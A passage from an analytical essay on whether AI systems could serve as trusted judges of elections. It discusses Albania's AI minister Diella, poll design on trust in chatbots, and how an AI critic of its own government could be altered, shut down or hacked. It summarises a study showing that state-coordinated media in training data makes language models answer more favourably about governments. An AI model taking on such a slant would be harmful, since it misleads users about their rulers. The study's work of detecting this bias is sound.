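But a statement can be good evidence even if the speaker risks nothing by making it. People leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds because it rarely sounds without smoke. Bayes' rule has no term for the speaker's risk. That risk matters with bishops because listeners cannot see their motives. Listeners might check a machine's reliability in other ways, such as testing it on past elections with undisputed results.

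The pope's message suggests that people's preference for human speakers may be partly a habit. He worries that they already treat AI as an all-knowing friend or an "oracle", and he wants schools to teach them to use it as a tool. He would have little to warn them about if human psychology prevented them from accepting a machine's authority. The experiments are mixed. Labeling arguments as AI-generated did not weaken them, but a robot preacher reduced donations. Children who grow up asking chatbots for advice may react differently.

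The habit is probably strongest where a legitimator asks people to do something dangerous. When González called on Chileans to stop work, they could see that he risked prison. If an AI system asked someone to face soldiers, she could fairly reply that the system would not be there with her. She might resent the request even if she believed everything the system said about the election, and better evidence would not answer her objection, because it concerns fairness. An AI system might therefore replace the bishops more easily as a judge of facts than as a leader of protest.

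### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government has already asked people to trust an AI system on the grounds that it can't be corrupted. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that the system, called Diella, would become minister for public procurement, the state's purchasing of goods and services. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) quotes his promise that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

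Diella's job is to vouch for contracts, not for Rama's right to govern. But corruption is a serious charge against any Albanian government, and the country is under pressure to reduce it before joining the European Union. According to Tirana Times, Rama said the system would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. If he is right, its approval would still be evidence even though it has nothing to lose.

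Diella's weakness is that the government whose contracts it checks also controls it. The same newspaper reports that the president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella. A corruption investigation into AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, soon raised further doubts. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) describes measures taken in December 2025 against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By August 2026 prosecutors had not indicted anyone, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.

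Criminals could defeat even a perfect AI evaluator by intimidating competitors. Prosecutors suspect that in 2025 kidnappers threatened to kill a technology entrepreneur unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An AI system can compare only the bids and complaints it receives. If threats have removed the honest competitors, it may correctly approve the best remaining bid and so certify a rigged contract as clean.

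Diella also has the face of a real person, the actor Anila Bisha, who lent it and her voice to the original chatbot. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Bisha went to court in February 2026, saying she had never agreed to become a minister. According to NDTV's *The Woman Fighting To Reclaim Her Face From Albania's 'AI Minister'*, she says her contract covered only the public services website and ended in December 2025. The government denies misusing her likeness. Unlike the Polish actors' boycott, Bisha's objection did not by itself take her off the screen, so people could learn of it only from the news.

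Rama was still defending the idea on 25 September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). His government says that people will be able to audit the system's decisions, but in August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Albanians could learn more about Diella from a record of rejected bids, especially from companies close to the government, than from its title of minister.

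### Trust in chatbots and what shapes their answers

Pollsters have begun to ask whether people trust chatbots more than politicians, journalists or clergy. The answers are easy to misread, because people who trust a chatbot have never had the chance to check its judgement of an election, as they often have with its explanation of a tax form, and may not have thought of asking for one. Pollsters would learn more by asking people whether they would believe a chatbot that told them the president had cheated, and whether they think their neighbours would. Their answers might also change once they knew who ran the chatbot, as they did for the Americans whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about ChatGPT's political bias.

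A government can influence a chatbot without running it. Language models learn from text, and where the state controls the press, much of the writing in the national language repeats the official view. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models gave answers more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That pattern could have other causes, so they looked more closely at China. They found state-coordinated news in training data, and training an open model on more of it made the model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions more positive. Commercial chatbots also gave more positive answers about the same leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

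A foreign chatbot that repeats a regime's view may help it more than state television does, because the company behind the chatbot seems to have no reason to flatter the regime. In this respect the chatbot resembles the patriot priest whose parishioners did not know about his politics. Asking several chatbots is little safeguard if they all learned from the same official newspapers. Their agreement is then little better evidence than a single answer, like the agreement of the five friends who all passed on one organiser's opinion.

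### Could an AI system condemn the government that hosts it?

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* doubts that AI reporters would challenge their creators. Software can criticize its owner, but the owner can usually change it or shut it down. A ministry's AI system is therefore in a weaker position than the staff of Belarusian television, who could at least resign and explain why.

If such a system did condemn the government, people would also have to ask whether it had malfunctioned or been hacked. Suppose an official AI system has the same record as the official council that rebels very rarely (2% of stolen elections and 0.1% of honest ones), but every election also carries a 1% chance that a fault or a hacker produces a condemnation. The system would then condemn about 3% of stolen elections and 1.1% of honest ones, so its condemnation would raise the voter's suspicion to only about 73%, rather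 than 95%. The government would blame a hacker, which it could not do with the newsreader Kazlovich because he confirmed his reasons to reporters.

A foreign company's chatbot is harder for a ruler to alter, but he can block it or threaten the company's business. The company also has its own interests, and Leo XIV is concerned that only a handful of firms control these systems. People could instead run a model whose files anyone can download. The government could not switch off every copy, but anyone, including the secret police, could alter one, and two copies might give different verdicts. No copy would have the standing to speak for the rest, much as no Burmese monastery could speak for the others.

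The most promising arrangement would give the software a narrower task. Before an election, a church, a bar association and a foreign university could publish a program that checks photographs of each polling station's results, along with its rule for declaring the count unreliable. Each would run the program separately and announce the outcome at the same hour, so everyone would know that others had heard it. Any citizen could repeat the calculation, so the ruler could not quietly change the verdict, and nobody would have to trust the software or its owner.

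This would be a faster version of what NAMFREL attempted in 1986. But people would still have to take the photographs in the polling stations, and local officials could shut them out, as some did then.
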